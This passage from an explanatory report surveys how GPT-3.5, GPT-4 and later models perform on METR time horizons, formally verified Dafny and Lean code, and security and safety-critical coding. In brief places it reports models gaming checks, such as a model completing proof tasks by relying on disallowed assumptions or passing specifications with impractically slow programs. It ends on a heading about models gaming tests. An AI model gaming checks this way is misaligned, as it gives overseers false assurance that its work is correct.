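*C* is the training compute, E is the average over a group of problems, and α and *k* are positive constants that OpenAI estimated from the smaller models. The logarithm makes small gains visible, since a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as one from 1% to 10%.

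An invented example shows how this kind of progress can look sudden. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute halves the left side of the equation. If the first model had a pass rate of 0.01%, the next five would have pass rates of 1%, 10%, 32%, 56% and 75%. With one attempt at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the first two models would solve about zero and two, and the ability would seem to appear with the third.

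OpenAI recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well the smaller models did on them. The prediction for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI published in a graph, was very accurate. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

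The forecast also left out problems that some of the models never solved, and these problems matter most in the dispute. OpenAI hypothesises that the same equation holds for them too, but the experiment could not test this. The result is still good evidence that much of GPT-4's coding ability grew from weaker versions of the same skill. It doesn't explain GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5, because the forecast compared GPT-4 with smaller models trained by similar methods.

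Other abilities were harder to forecast from smaller models. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, earlier models had done worse as they became larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Ability measured in minutes

METR's time horizon is less likely to produce a zero, because its tasks range from a few seconds to many hours. Kwa and colleagues had skilled people attempt most of the tasks, and measured a task's length as the average time of those who succeeded. Picking out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names takes three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

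Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or failure. The 50% horizon is the task length at which a logistic curve fitted to these results gives a 50% chance of success. A four-minute horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the original estimates, and METR revised the one for GPT-4 in January 2026:

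| Model | Release | Original 50% horizon | Revised 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor | February 2019 | 2 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds | not re-estimated |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes (range 1.6 to 6.9) |

On this scale even GPT-2 had some ability, and every later model improved on it several times over. GPT-4's horizon was 9 times GPT-3.5's by the original estimate and about 6 times by the revised one. The long-run trend, a doubling about every seven months, would have given a factor of 3.3 in the year between them. But even if GPT-3.5's horizon was exactly 36 seconds, the revised range for GPT-4 is consistent with any factor from 2.7 to 11.5, so GPT-4 may have been far ahead of the trend or slightly behind it.

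The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are also less certain than they appear in the table. They come from the substitutes davinci-002 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which Kwa and colleagues plotted at the originals' release dates. If these substitutes were better than the originals, the true early horizons were shorter.

The original set also combined two very different kinds of task. Sixty-six were single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds, and nearly all the others took at least a minute and often involved using tools. Success rates jump at the boundary between them, which the smooth curve doesn't capture. GPT-3.5's 36-second horizon falls in the gap, so it comes more from the fitted curve than from tasks of that length. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are also on opposite sides of the boundary, so part of the difference between their horizons may reflect the change in the kind of task.

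METR's revision used 228 tasks instead of 170 and lowered the estimate for the first GPT-4 by 35%. The estimate for the November 2023 version fell further, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, which erased its apparent lead over the first GPT-4. METR did not re-estimate the three older models, partly because doing so would have required substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. GPT-4's horizon falls in this 2-to-30-minute range, where a small difference in ability can move the estimate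 by several minutes. The part of GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 from 36 seconds to 2 minutes falls outside this range, so at least that part looks substantial.

Their data also count against taking the formula *p*^*L* too literally. If failures were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model usually either can or can't do a particular task, which suggests that some failures come from lacking a skill and that more attempts won't fix them.

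Kwa and colleagues reviewed 31 failed attempts by the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by the reasoning model o1. In 12 of its attempts, GPT-4 kept repeating an action that had already failed, while o1 did so in 2. Poor planning or a poor choice of tools accounted for only 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's. Much of the later growth in time horizons therefore seems to have come from models getting better at recovering from mistakes.

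The smoothness of METR's trend is weak evidence against sudden jumps. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the logistic curve almost guarantees a steady-looking trend, since a new model that solves one more task will usually appear to continue it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a different assumption, that the human times are exact. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

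By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is almost 700 times GPT-4's revised horizon, though the tasks have changed since GPT-4 was measured.

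Models have improved less at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI models useful. Within a year, though, newer models had risen from clearly below METR's standard for designing evaluations to borderline above it.

### A smooth change can still cross a threshold

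Partial credit is the right way to test whether an ability grew gradually, but it is a poor measure of usefulness. A program with one wrong line may not run, and a plan that starts by picking up a block from underneath another is useless, however good the remaining steps are.

In the ten-step example, suppose a user has a validator and can keep requesting independent new plans. At 75% reliability per step, the first valid plan takes about 18 attempts on average. At 90%, it takes about 3. Without a validator, the 90% model would still be unreliable, since about two plans in three would fail, but at 99% about nine in ten would work. Gradual improvement in each step therefore makes a useless model useful at some point, which depends on the user's needs and how much effort checking takes. Nguyen and Fithian's finding makes the benefit of repeated attempts less certain, because a model that lacks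 a necessary skill may fail every time.

The strongest candidate for a threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is the use of error messages to fix code. When Silver and colleagues had the models write planning programs, debugging raised GPT-4's success rate from 10% to 90% in one domain but did not seem to help GPT-3.5. Debugging here resembles the techniques that Wei and colleagues call emergent because they help only larger models. But we can't tell from comparing only two models, which differ in unknown ways, whether the change was sudden or whether size caused it.

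*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts both sides of the dispute into one formula. A model of size *s* has an underlying score *Z*ₛ that varies from task to task, and the test reports only how often this score exceeds a threshold τ:

*A*ₛ = P(*Z*ₛ > τ).

The reported ability *A*ₛ can rise steeply even if the underlying scores improve smoothly. The book's remedy is to use continuous scores where possible, vary the prompts and compare tasks of equal difficulty. It also proposes looking for emergence in a model's internal mechanisms instead of its test scores. Outside researchers can't do this for GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 because OpenAI never released the networks.

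A smooth loss curve does not rule out an abrupt change inside a model. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports reorganisations visible in the vocabulary of a model's output but not in its loss curve. Because the models are small, this is only indirect evidence about GPT-4's planning.

Others object to the definition of emergence itself. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that if developers had built only large models, nobody would know whether small ones lacked an ability, so whether it counted as emergent would depend partly on which models existed. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some studies have questioned how widely the smooth-improvement result applies. It also notes that other studies call any ability "emergent" if developers did not explicitly train it. In that looser sense, GPT-4's Blocksworld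 successes might count as emergent, but GPT-3.5's programming would not, because OpenAI had trained that model on code.

The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* extends the term "emergent abilities" to reasoning models. These models produced the sharpest rise in planning scores, but Wei and colleagues' definition doesn't cover that rise well, because the models differ from GPT-4 in training as well as in size.

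## Could these models write programs that can be proved correct?

GPT-4 could write short programs that a computer then proved correct, but it needed a lot of help from the prompt. Given only a description of each problem, it produced a proved program with an adequate specification for 19% of a set of simple exercises, compared with 58% when the prompt included similar solved examples. GPT-3.5 rarely produced even valid syntax in the language used for these exercises. By 2026, models could prove nearly all the small programs in several standard benchmarks, and writing the right specification had become the harder part.

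### What a proof adds to a test

Even the hundreds of extra tests that EvalPlus adds to each HumanEval problem leave most inputs unchecked. Formal verification covers all of them. The programmer writes a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do, and a machine checks a proof that the program meets it. In Dafny, a language first developed at Microsoft Research, the program, its specification and hints for the proof all go in one file. This Dafny function finds the largest number in a list:

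```
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> a[j] <= m
  ensures exists j :: 0 <= j < a.Length && a[j] == m
{
  m := a[0];
  var n := 1;
  while n < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= n <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] <= m
    invariant exists j :: 0 <= j < n && a[j] == m
  {
    if a[n] > m { m := a[n]; }
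    n := n + 1;
  }
}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which must hold before the function runs. Here it excludes empty lists, which have no largest number. The "ensures" lines are the postconditions, which must hold when the function finishes. In this case, no element can be larger than m, and m must be one of the elements.

The loop is the difficult part, because the list can have any length. The loop invariants require m to be the largest of the first n elements before and after every pass. Dafny checks that this holds at the start, when n is 1 and m is the first element. It then checks that if the invariants hold before a pass, they also hold after it. When the loop stops, n equals the length of the list, so m is the largest element of the whole list, as the postconditions require. This proof by induction covers every non-empty list without running the program. Dafny also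 proves that the loop ends and never reads outside the list.

To verify a program, Dafny turns the conditions into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, the solver that also checked some of GPT-4's plans. Z3 can fail to find a proof even when the program is correct, so programmers often have to add hints, such as the invariants here. The function would run the same way without them, but Dafny could not verify it.

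### How a wrong program can pass

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A function that finds the largest number in a list needs one postcondition saying that no element is larger than the result, and another saying that the result is in the list. Without the first, a function that always returned the first element would pass. Without the second, 8 would be an acceptable answer for the list 5, 3, 7. With no postcondition at all, Dafny accepts any program that ends and doesn't crash.

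In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) call a specification strong if its postcondition allows exactly one output for every input that the precondition permits, and weak if it allows more than one for some input. In one of their examples, a function works out how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its postcondition requires only that the answer isn't negative. For a ladder with one rung at a height of 463 and a maximum step of 1, the right answer is 462, but a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the postcondition.

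Their tool proves that a specification is strong by calling the function twice on the same input and using Dafny to show, from the specification alone, that the two results must be equal. To prove that a specification is weak, it looks for a second program that also passes verification but gives a different output for the same input.

A strong specification can still be wrong, because the only output it allows may be incorrect. A weak specification isn't always a mistake, since some tasks, such as finding a shortest route, can have several correct answers.

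### GPT-4 writing Dafny

*Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 could write the program, specification and hints together. In a pilot with 50 problems, GPT-3.5 wrote only five syntactically correct solutions, while GPT-4 wrote 16 that passed Dafny's verifier. The main test therefore left out GPT-3.5. It used 178 simple problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The Python solutions were public, but no Dafny versions existed for GPT-4 to memorise.

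The researchers compared three prompts. The first contained only the problem description. The second added the function's opening line and three tests. The third worked in two stages. GPT-4 first described the postconditions in English, and a program used that description to find the five most similar problems among 50 that the researchers had solved by hand. GPT-4 then received the new problem along with the solutions to those five, explained step by step. It had five attempts at each problem.

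Because Dafny accepts programs with weak or missing postconditions, two of the researchers also read every verified program and judged its specification.

| Prompt (178 problems) | Passed the verifier | Passed and had a postcondition | Passed and had a strong postcondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 104 (58%) | 56 | 34 (19%) |
| Description, opening line and tests | 95 (53%) | 30 | 18 (10%) |
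| Five similar solved problems | 114 (64%) | 114 | 103 (58%) |

The three prompts had almost the same pass rates in the verifier, but nearly half of the programs from the plainest prompt had no postcondition, so Dafny had proved very little about them. In another case, GPT-4 had to interleave three lists, but its postcondition only required the result to be three times as long as each of them, so any list of that length would have passed, whatever it contained.

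The 58% figure may be slightly too high. When Silva and colleagues rechecked 218 methods from this project, they found that 19 specifications labelled strong were weak. Even if all 19 were among GPT-4's 103 successes when it was given solved examples, its score would be 47%.

Adding the opening line and tests usually helps with ordinary code, but it lowered the score here. Misu and colleagues don't establish why. GPT-4 wrote postconditions less often, so the tests may have led it to treat the exercise as ordinary programming.

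### What blocked the proofs

With the simplest prompt, most failures came from mistakes in writing Dafny rather than from faulty logic. Of the 73 programs that did not verify, 51 had syntax errors and 14 used types or functions that Dafny could not find. GPT-4's training data probably contained little Dafny code. Misu and colleagues found only 188 Dafny repositories on GitHub, whereas OpenAI had trained Codex on 159 gigabytes of Python.

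With the solved examples in the prompt, fewer programs had these errors, and proof failures became more common. Among the 61 unverified programs, 23 had a loop invariant that failed and 13 had a postcondition that Dafny could not establish. Sometimes the program was wrong, and sometimes it was correct but GPT-4 had written a faulty specification for it.

These results partly support the doubt that coding skill would carry over to formal work. GPT-4 solved 67% of HumanEval in one attempt, but with a plain prompt it wrote adequately specified, verified Dafny for only 19% of these problems in five attempts. Giving it five relevant examples tripled that figure, so much of the shortfall came from unfamiliarity with the language and with writing specifications. People found the work hard too. The same two researchers needed about 220 hours to write the 50 handmade solutions, although they already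 had Python versions.

*DafnyBench* (Loughridge, Ahrenbach and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model can complete a proof when the program and its specification are already written. It uses 782 verified programs, most of them from GitHub, with the loop invariants and other hints removed. The model had to put back enough hints for Dafny to verify the program, without changing the preconditions or postconditions or switching off the checks. It had ten attempts at each program and received Dafny's error messages after each failure.

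Dafny could verify 26.9% of the programs without hints. The last column therefore estimates each model's success on the remaining programs, assuming that it passed all those that needed no hints.

| Model | All programs | Programs that needed hints (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 26.9% | 0% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 28.0% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59.3% | 44% |
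| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.8% | 45% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 67.8% | 56% |

GPT-4 Turbo was about twice as successful as GPT-3.5 Turbo on the programs that needed help. GPT-3.5 Turbo still did much better than expected from the pilot with whole programs, because it had correct Dafny code to work from. Success fell as programs became longer and needed more hints. The best models verified about 54% of the programs on the first attempt and, with the help of error messages, levelled off at about 65% after five. Some of the programs may have been in the models' training data, which would have raised their scores.

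### A proof for an encryption program

In 2023 Galois, a software verification company, tried GPT-4 on code written in C, a language GPT-4 handled well. Galois' *Applying GPT-4 to SAW Formal Verification* describes an attempt to prove the memory safety of salsa20, an encryption program of about 150 lines. Memory safety means that the program never reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it.

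GPT-4 supplied preconditions for the company's verification tool, SAW, which then checked every input they allowed. It did not write the program or the proof. If a function reads element number 10 of an array, for instance, the precondition has to require at least 11 elements, because C counts from zero. The prompt contained five small examples, and when a proof failed, a script returned SAW's error messages to GPT-4. GPT-4 used them to correct some of its preconditions, although such messages must have been rare in its training data. This process produced a complete memory-safety proof for salsa20.

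The prototype took less than 20 hours to build. Google's PaLM-2-Code and five leading open models failed the same task, even after the researcher adjusted the prompts for them. The comparison did not include GPT-3.5.

This is good evidence that GPT-4 could apply its knowledge of C in an unfamiliar notation, but it comes from one small program. Memory safety is also a limited property, because a cipher can be memory-safe and still encrypt incorrectly. The proof covers only calls that meet its preconditions. If GPT-4 had required an array of 100 elements where 11 were enough, SAW could still have completed the proof, but the proof would not have covered calls with shorter arrays. Galois describes real codebases as much more complex and concludes that nobody should blindly trust such models in high-stakes work.

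### Asking for the code, specification and proof

In 2025, researchers began testing the whole process in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematics. Dafny leaves most of the proof to Z3, but a Lean proof usually has to spell out many more steps, and a small core program checks each one.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 189 programming problems and scored their code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems and a satisfactory specification for 52.3%, but completed only 4.9% of the proofs in one attempt. With Lean's error messages and up to 64 rounds of correction, the best proof rate was 20.1%.

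*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter test with 161 problems adapted from HumanEval. The model writes a specification and proves that it is equivalent to a hidden reference specification, then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. No method completed more than one problem.

In the largest comparison, *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), models received the specification and had to write only the program and proof. It covered Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust programs).

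| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The models wrote programs easily but had much more trouble with the proofs. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean was hardest because developers had trained the models mainly on mathematical proofs in Lean and because most tasks allowed only five attempts. They also repeated *DafnyBench*, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 89%. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the repeat kept the original prompts and pass criteria, so the rise from 68% mostly reflects better models, though contamination may also have contributed.

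### The proofs that models can now write

Proof rates in Lean rose steeply within a year. Three studies from 2026 used the same problems again: *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters), *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao) and *P³*.

| Task | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER: specification, program and proof | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
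| VERINA: program and proof for a given specification | 15% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 72% (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| 423 Lean tasks from the vericoding benchmark | about 22% (GPT-5) | 95% (GPT-5.4) |

The 22% assumes that the 423 tasks are those from VERINA and two smaller sources, which add up to exactly that number.

Better models were only part of the reason scores rose. GPT-5.4 could also search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 calls per task. Yao ran newer models from American companies under the 2025 method, without extended reasoning, and scores hardly changed. Planning the program and its proof together raised Gemini 3 Pro's VERINA score from 59% to 72%.

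The modest CLEVER score is mostly due to errors in the benchmark. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, and the CLEVER team accepted every finding. Four problems, including one of those 80, were impossible as set. Two of the four were impossible because they depended on unsolved questions in mathematics. A common mistake was to write "the input is valid and the output is correct" instead of "if the input is valid, the output is correct". No program can satisfy the first version when the input is invalid. Claude Opus 4.6, working from its own specifications, completed 151 of the 157 feasible problems with specifications that the audit judged valid.

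Agents have also done well on other sets of proofs. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports Lean proofs for every theorem in VeriContest, a set of programming-contest problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved all 100 proof tasks from a set of software projects, but only 89 without relying on disallowed assumptions.

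Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (2026) tests whether AI systems can write both the code and the proofs for 43 multi-module projects. The strongest system completed 27, and all the systems failed on the same ten. The main obstacle was organising the work across a project, since the agents could handle individual proofs.

AI models can now write machine-checked proofs about major open problems in mathematics. In December 2026, Lean accepted an OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the result means a space can match the four-dimensional sphere continuously without matching it smoothly.

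These results show that skill at coding can extend to formal proof. Proofs suit models well in one respect, because the checker reliably identifies failures and the model can keep trying.

### The specification is still a separate problem

Dafny and Lean can check whether a program meets a formal specification, but no similar tool exists to check whether the specification matches what a person wanted. Likewise, the planner in LLM+P couldn't check whether GPT-4's problem files matched the intended task.

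A high verification rate can therefore be weak evidence that programs are correct. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to rerun an earlier method for writing programs through Dafny. The verifier accepted 99.1% of its HumanEval programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The solved example in the prompt had none either, so this was more a fault of the set-up than of the model. In the paper's own system, every program had to meet a separately written specification, yet 11% to 15% of the verified programs failed hidden tests.

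When models do write specifications, they can make subtle errors. In one problem from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a program had to pair up numbers that share no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that required only that the two numbers not both be even, which would allow 3 and 6. On another problem, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification so strict that it rejected correct solutions.

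Existing code can also mislead a model. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications written for incorrect programs. Most rejected the faulty code, but in 82% of the cases where GPT-5.5's accepted it, the model had followed the code instead of the requirement, so verification would treat the bug as intended behaviour.

People make similar mistakes, as CLEVER's 80 faulty references show. Silva and colleagues describe another case in IronFleet, a verified distributed system. Its specification did not require the system to carry out each request only once, so the system still passed verification after researchers disabled the code that caught duplicate requests.

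Tests can catch many of these errors if they include wrong answers that the specification should reject. In one VERINA problem, the function removes the item at position 2 (counting from 0) from the list [1, 2, 3, 4, 5], which leaves [1, 2, 4, 5]. The specification has to reject [1, 2, 4] because it is too short, [2, 2, 4, 5] because an earlier item has changed, and [1, 2, 4, 4] because a later one has. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), tests of this kind reliably exposed faulty specifications across 110 programs. But these tests work only for requirements that somebody thought to test. For instance, specifications often leave out speed, and *P³* notes that models sometimes satisfy them with programs far too slow to use.

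Sometimes the original request is ambiguous. Sosso and colleagues found that the descriptions of 13 CLEVER problems could reasonably be read differently from the reference. Claude could write a valid specification for its own reading and prove a program correct against it, but only the person who wanted the program could say which reading was right.

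## Can code and plans from these models be trusted where failure is dangerous?

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were not reliable enough to write code or plans for safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure people or cause serious damage, unless something else caught their mistakes. The same is true of newer models. Benchmarks are far too small to demonstrate the low failure rates such systems need, and many programs that work still have security flaws. Independent checks exist for much code and for fully specified plans, but no program can check whether an analyst has overlooked a hazard.

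### What a certifier needs to see

Companies that write software for civil aircraft normally follow DO-178C, a standard that the American and European aviation authorities accept. It grades software by the harm a failure could do, from Level A, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, to Level E, where a failure would not affect safety. Higher levels have more objectives and require someone other than the developer to check more of the work.

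Much of the evidence concerns traceability. Developers have to link every requirement to its code and tests, and link the code back to the requirements. They have to explain or remove any code that serves no requirement, even if it works. At Level A, tests also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose thrust reversers may open only when the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. Three tests are enough to show this, one with both conditions true, one with only the wheels on the ground, and one with only the lever pulled.

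A HumanEval score provides very little of this evidence, since the benchmark doesn't require anyone to show which requirement each line of code serves. An LLM can write requirements and tests as well as code, but if it misunderstands the task, all three may contain the same mistake and agree with one another.

### A perfect score would not be enough

Regulators generally expect a failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. That target applies to the whole aircraft system. DO-178C sets no failure rate for the software itself, because nobody can establish such a low rate by testing.

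The arithmetic is simple. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate that remains possible |
|---|---|
| 164 (a perfect HumanEval score) | 1.8% |
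| 500 (a perfect SWE-bench Verified score) | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | one in a billion |

A model with a perfect HumanEval score could still get one program in 55 wrong. A single aircraft would need more than 340,000 years to fly three billion hours.

A benchmark estimates what share of a model's programs are faulty, whereas the aviation target limits how often a system fails in use. A faulty program may run for years before an input exposes the fault. Even so, a project with 1,000 functions, each with a 1.8% chance of being wrong, would have an average of 18 faulty functions before code review.

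The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the real work. Running one problem 100 times is not the same as running 100 problems, since a model that fails a problem once often fails it again. Short Python exercises do not represent flight software well. METR's stricter published threshold, 80% success, still allows one failure in five. Planning scores fall short too, since even o1-preview failed 13 of 600 small Blocksworld problems, where the rules are complete and nothing unexpected happens.

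### Security flaws in code that works

An average failure rate is even less useful when someone is trying to cause a failure. An attacker can search for the one input that breaks a program, so a flaw that almost never shows up in ordinary use can still be dangerous.

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on Codex. They wrote 89 incomplete programs in which an obvious continuation could introduce a known security weakness. Copilot offered up to 25 continuations for each, and a code scanner or one of the researchers checked the completed programs for that weakness. About 40% of the 1,689 completed programs were vulnerable.

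One of their examples of such a weakness is a C program for a shopping list. It asks how many items the user wants and reserves memory for that many without checking the answer. If the user enters −1, the number wraps around to an enormous positive one, and the program tries to reserve far more memory than it should.

Pearce and colleagues chose situations where mistakes were likely, so 40% is not the rate for ordinary code. They counted a program as vulnerable only if it definitely was, and they did not test whether it worked. They suggest that Copilot made these mistakes because it writes the most likely continuation of the code before it, and insecure patterns are common in public code. A 2023 replication cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%.

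Tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also found many flaws. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) cites most of the results below. The Java result comes from earlier work by Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, who later wrote *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026).

| Model | Code tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 21 programs | 5 secure without further prompting |
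| ChatGPT | 48 Java tasks using security functions | about 70% of outputs misused the functions |
| GPT-4 | 2,500 PHP websites | at least 11% exploitable |
| Nine LLMs | 331,000 C programs | at least 62% vulnerable |

These figures don't show that GPT-4 wrote safer code than ChatGPT, because the tasks, languages and methods all differ. The method alone can change the result a lot. In one study of Copilot's code, a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of the samples, while people reading the code found it in 74%.

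Santos de Moura and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving 32 newer models the same 119 tasks in five languages. The prompts involve a risky operation but don't mention security. Each model wrote 100 programs per task, and the researchers ran every program through ordinary tests and an attack designed to exploit the likely flaw.

In OpenAI's leading models, the share of programs that worked but did not withstand the attack fell from about 30% for GPT-4o to about 10% for GPT-5, and was 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro it was 28%, although 94% of its programs worked. A model can therefore become much better at ordinary coding while still producing nearly as many working programs that are open to attack.

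Some flaws appeared in code from almost every model. One was log injection, where a program copies a user's text into its activity log without removing line breaks, so an attacker can add a false entry. Newer versions also made mistakes that older ones had mostly avoided. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code often let integers overflow, which Gemini 2.5 Pro's had almost never done. So a safety case based on tests of one model may not hold for its successor.

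The design of the programming tools made a large difference. Among working programs written to check a digital signature, 73% of those in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The Python library reads a signed message only if the programmer states which signing algorithm to accept, which prevents the common mistake. This kind of protection works regardless of what the model has learned about security.

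### Do assistants make programmers less secure?

In practice a programmer decides what to keep, and might correct a model's mistakes or accept them without noticing. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 33 people access to Codex and had 14 others work without it. Most were students. Everyone could search the web, and the analysis covers five tasks:

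| Task | Fully secure answers with Codex | Fully secure answers without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a row to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Format a number in C | 21% | 14% |

People with Codex did worse on four tasks, but the control group was so small that each person in it accounts for seven percentage points. When Perry and colleagues pooled the tasks and adjusted for experience, student status and security training, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with Codex, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.056). Some mistakes, such as using trivially weak ciphers, were significantly more common with Codex.

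The study's evidence on overconfidence is more consistent. On every task, people with Codex rated their answers as more secure, on average, than the control group rated theirs. One participant received working encryption code that did not return the tag that lets a recipient detect tampering, and so assumed the tag was unnecessary.

Other experiments found less harm. In *Lost at C* (2022), 58 students wrote a linked list (a chain of connected records) in C, some of them with help from a smaller OpenAI code model. The assistant made the code work better and increased critical security bugs by at most about 10%. This doesn't clearly conflict with the results of Perry and colleagues, who also found no clear effect on their C task. Mousavi and colleagues describe another study, in which 25 people used Copilot and it improved security only on the more complex problem.

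Mousavi and colleagues tested 44 professional developers, who each did one Java task with Copilot and another without it. Copilot, which ran on GPT-4o, helped the developers write working code but did not significantly improve security. Only two developers explicitly considered security in their prompts, although the researchers had told them all that it would count. Many did not notice that their finished code was insecure. When the researchers later asked Copilot for secure code, it fixed some of the mistakes but not all.

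These studies are small, and none directly tested GPT-3.5 or the original GPT-4. They don't settle whether assistants make programmers' code less secure overall, but they give better support to the narrower claim that a person working with an assistant can't be relied on to catch security problems. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers, similarly found that assistants left out security measures unless someone asked for them, so the security of the code depended heavily on what the engineer already knew.

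### Hazard analysis and control code

Before engineers can write requirements for a dangerous system, they have to work out what could go wrong. In one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they ask of each command in the system whether it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it or give it at the wrong time. In a car with automatic brakes, for example, withholding the brake command could cause a collision, and so could braking hard on a clear motorway.

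Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, used ChatGPT for STPA on an automatic emergency brake and an electricity management system. They compared several ways of dividing the work between ChatGPT and people. ChatGPT alone was not reliable enough, but a carefully designed division of labour could produce better results than human experts. Following common advice on writing prompts made no significant difference.

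Two systems are too few to show how often this would work, but the result makes sense. An expert can easily discard a silly suggestion, and one good suggestion may reveal a hazard that everyone had missed. ChatGPT's omissions are more dangerous, because a reader cannot tell from a list of 20 plausible hazards that the most important one is missing.

Control code is easier to check. In *LLM4PLC*, Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open models write code for programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run factory machinery. The models revised their code using error reports from a grammar checker, a compiler and a formal verification tool. Together with better prompts and extra training for the open models, this raised the success rate from 47% to 72%. Experts' ratings of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

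The checks turned poor code into code that experts thought fairly good, but more than a quarter of the attempts still failed. That failure rate may be acceptable for drafts, because the tools can reject the failures before anyone loads them onto a machine. It would be intolerable if the factory ran the model's code directly.

### When the model games the test

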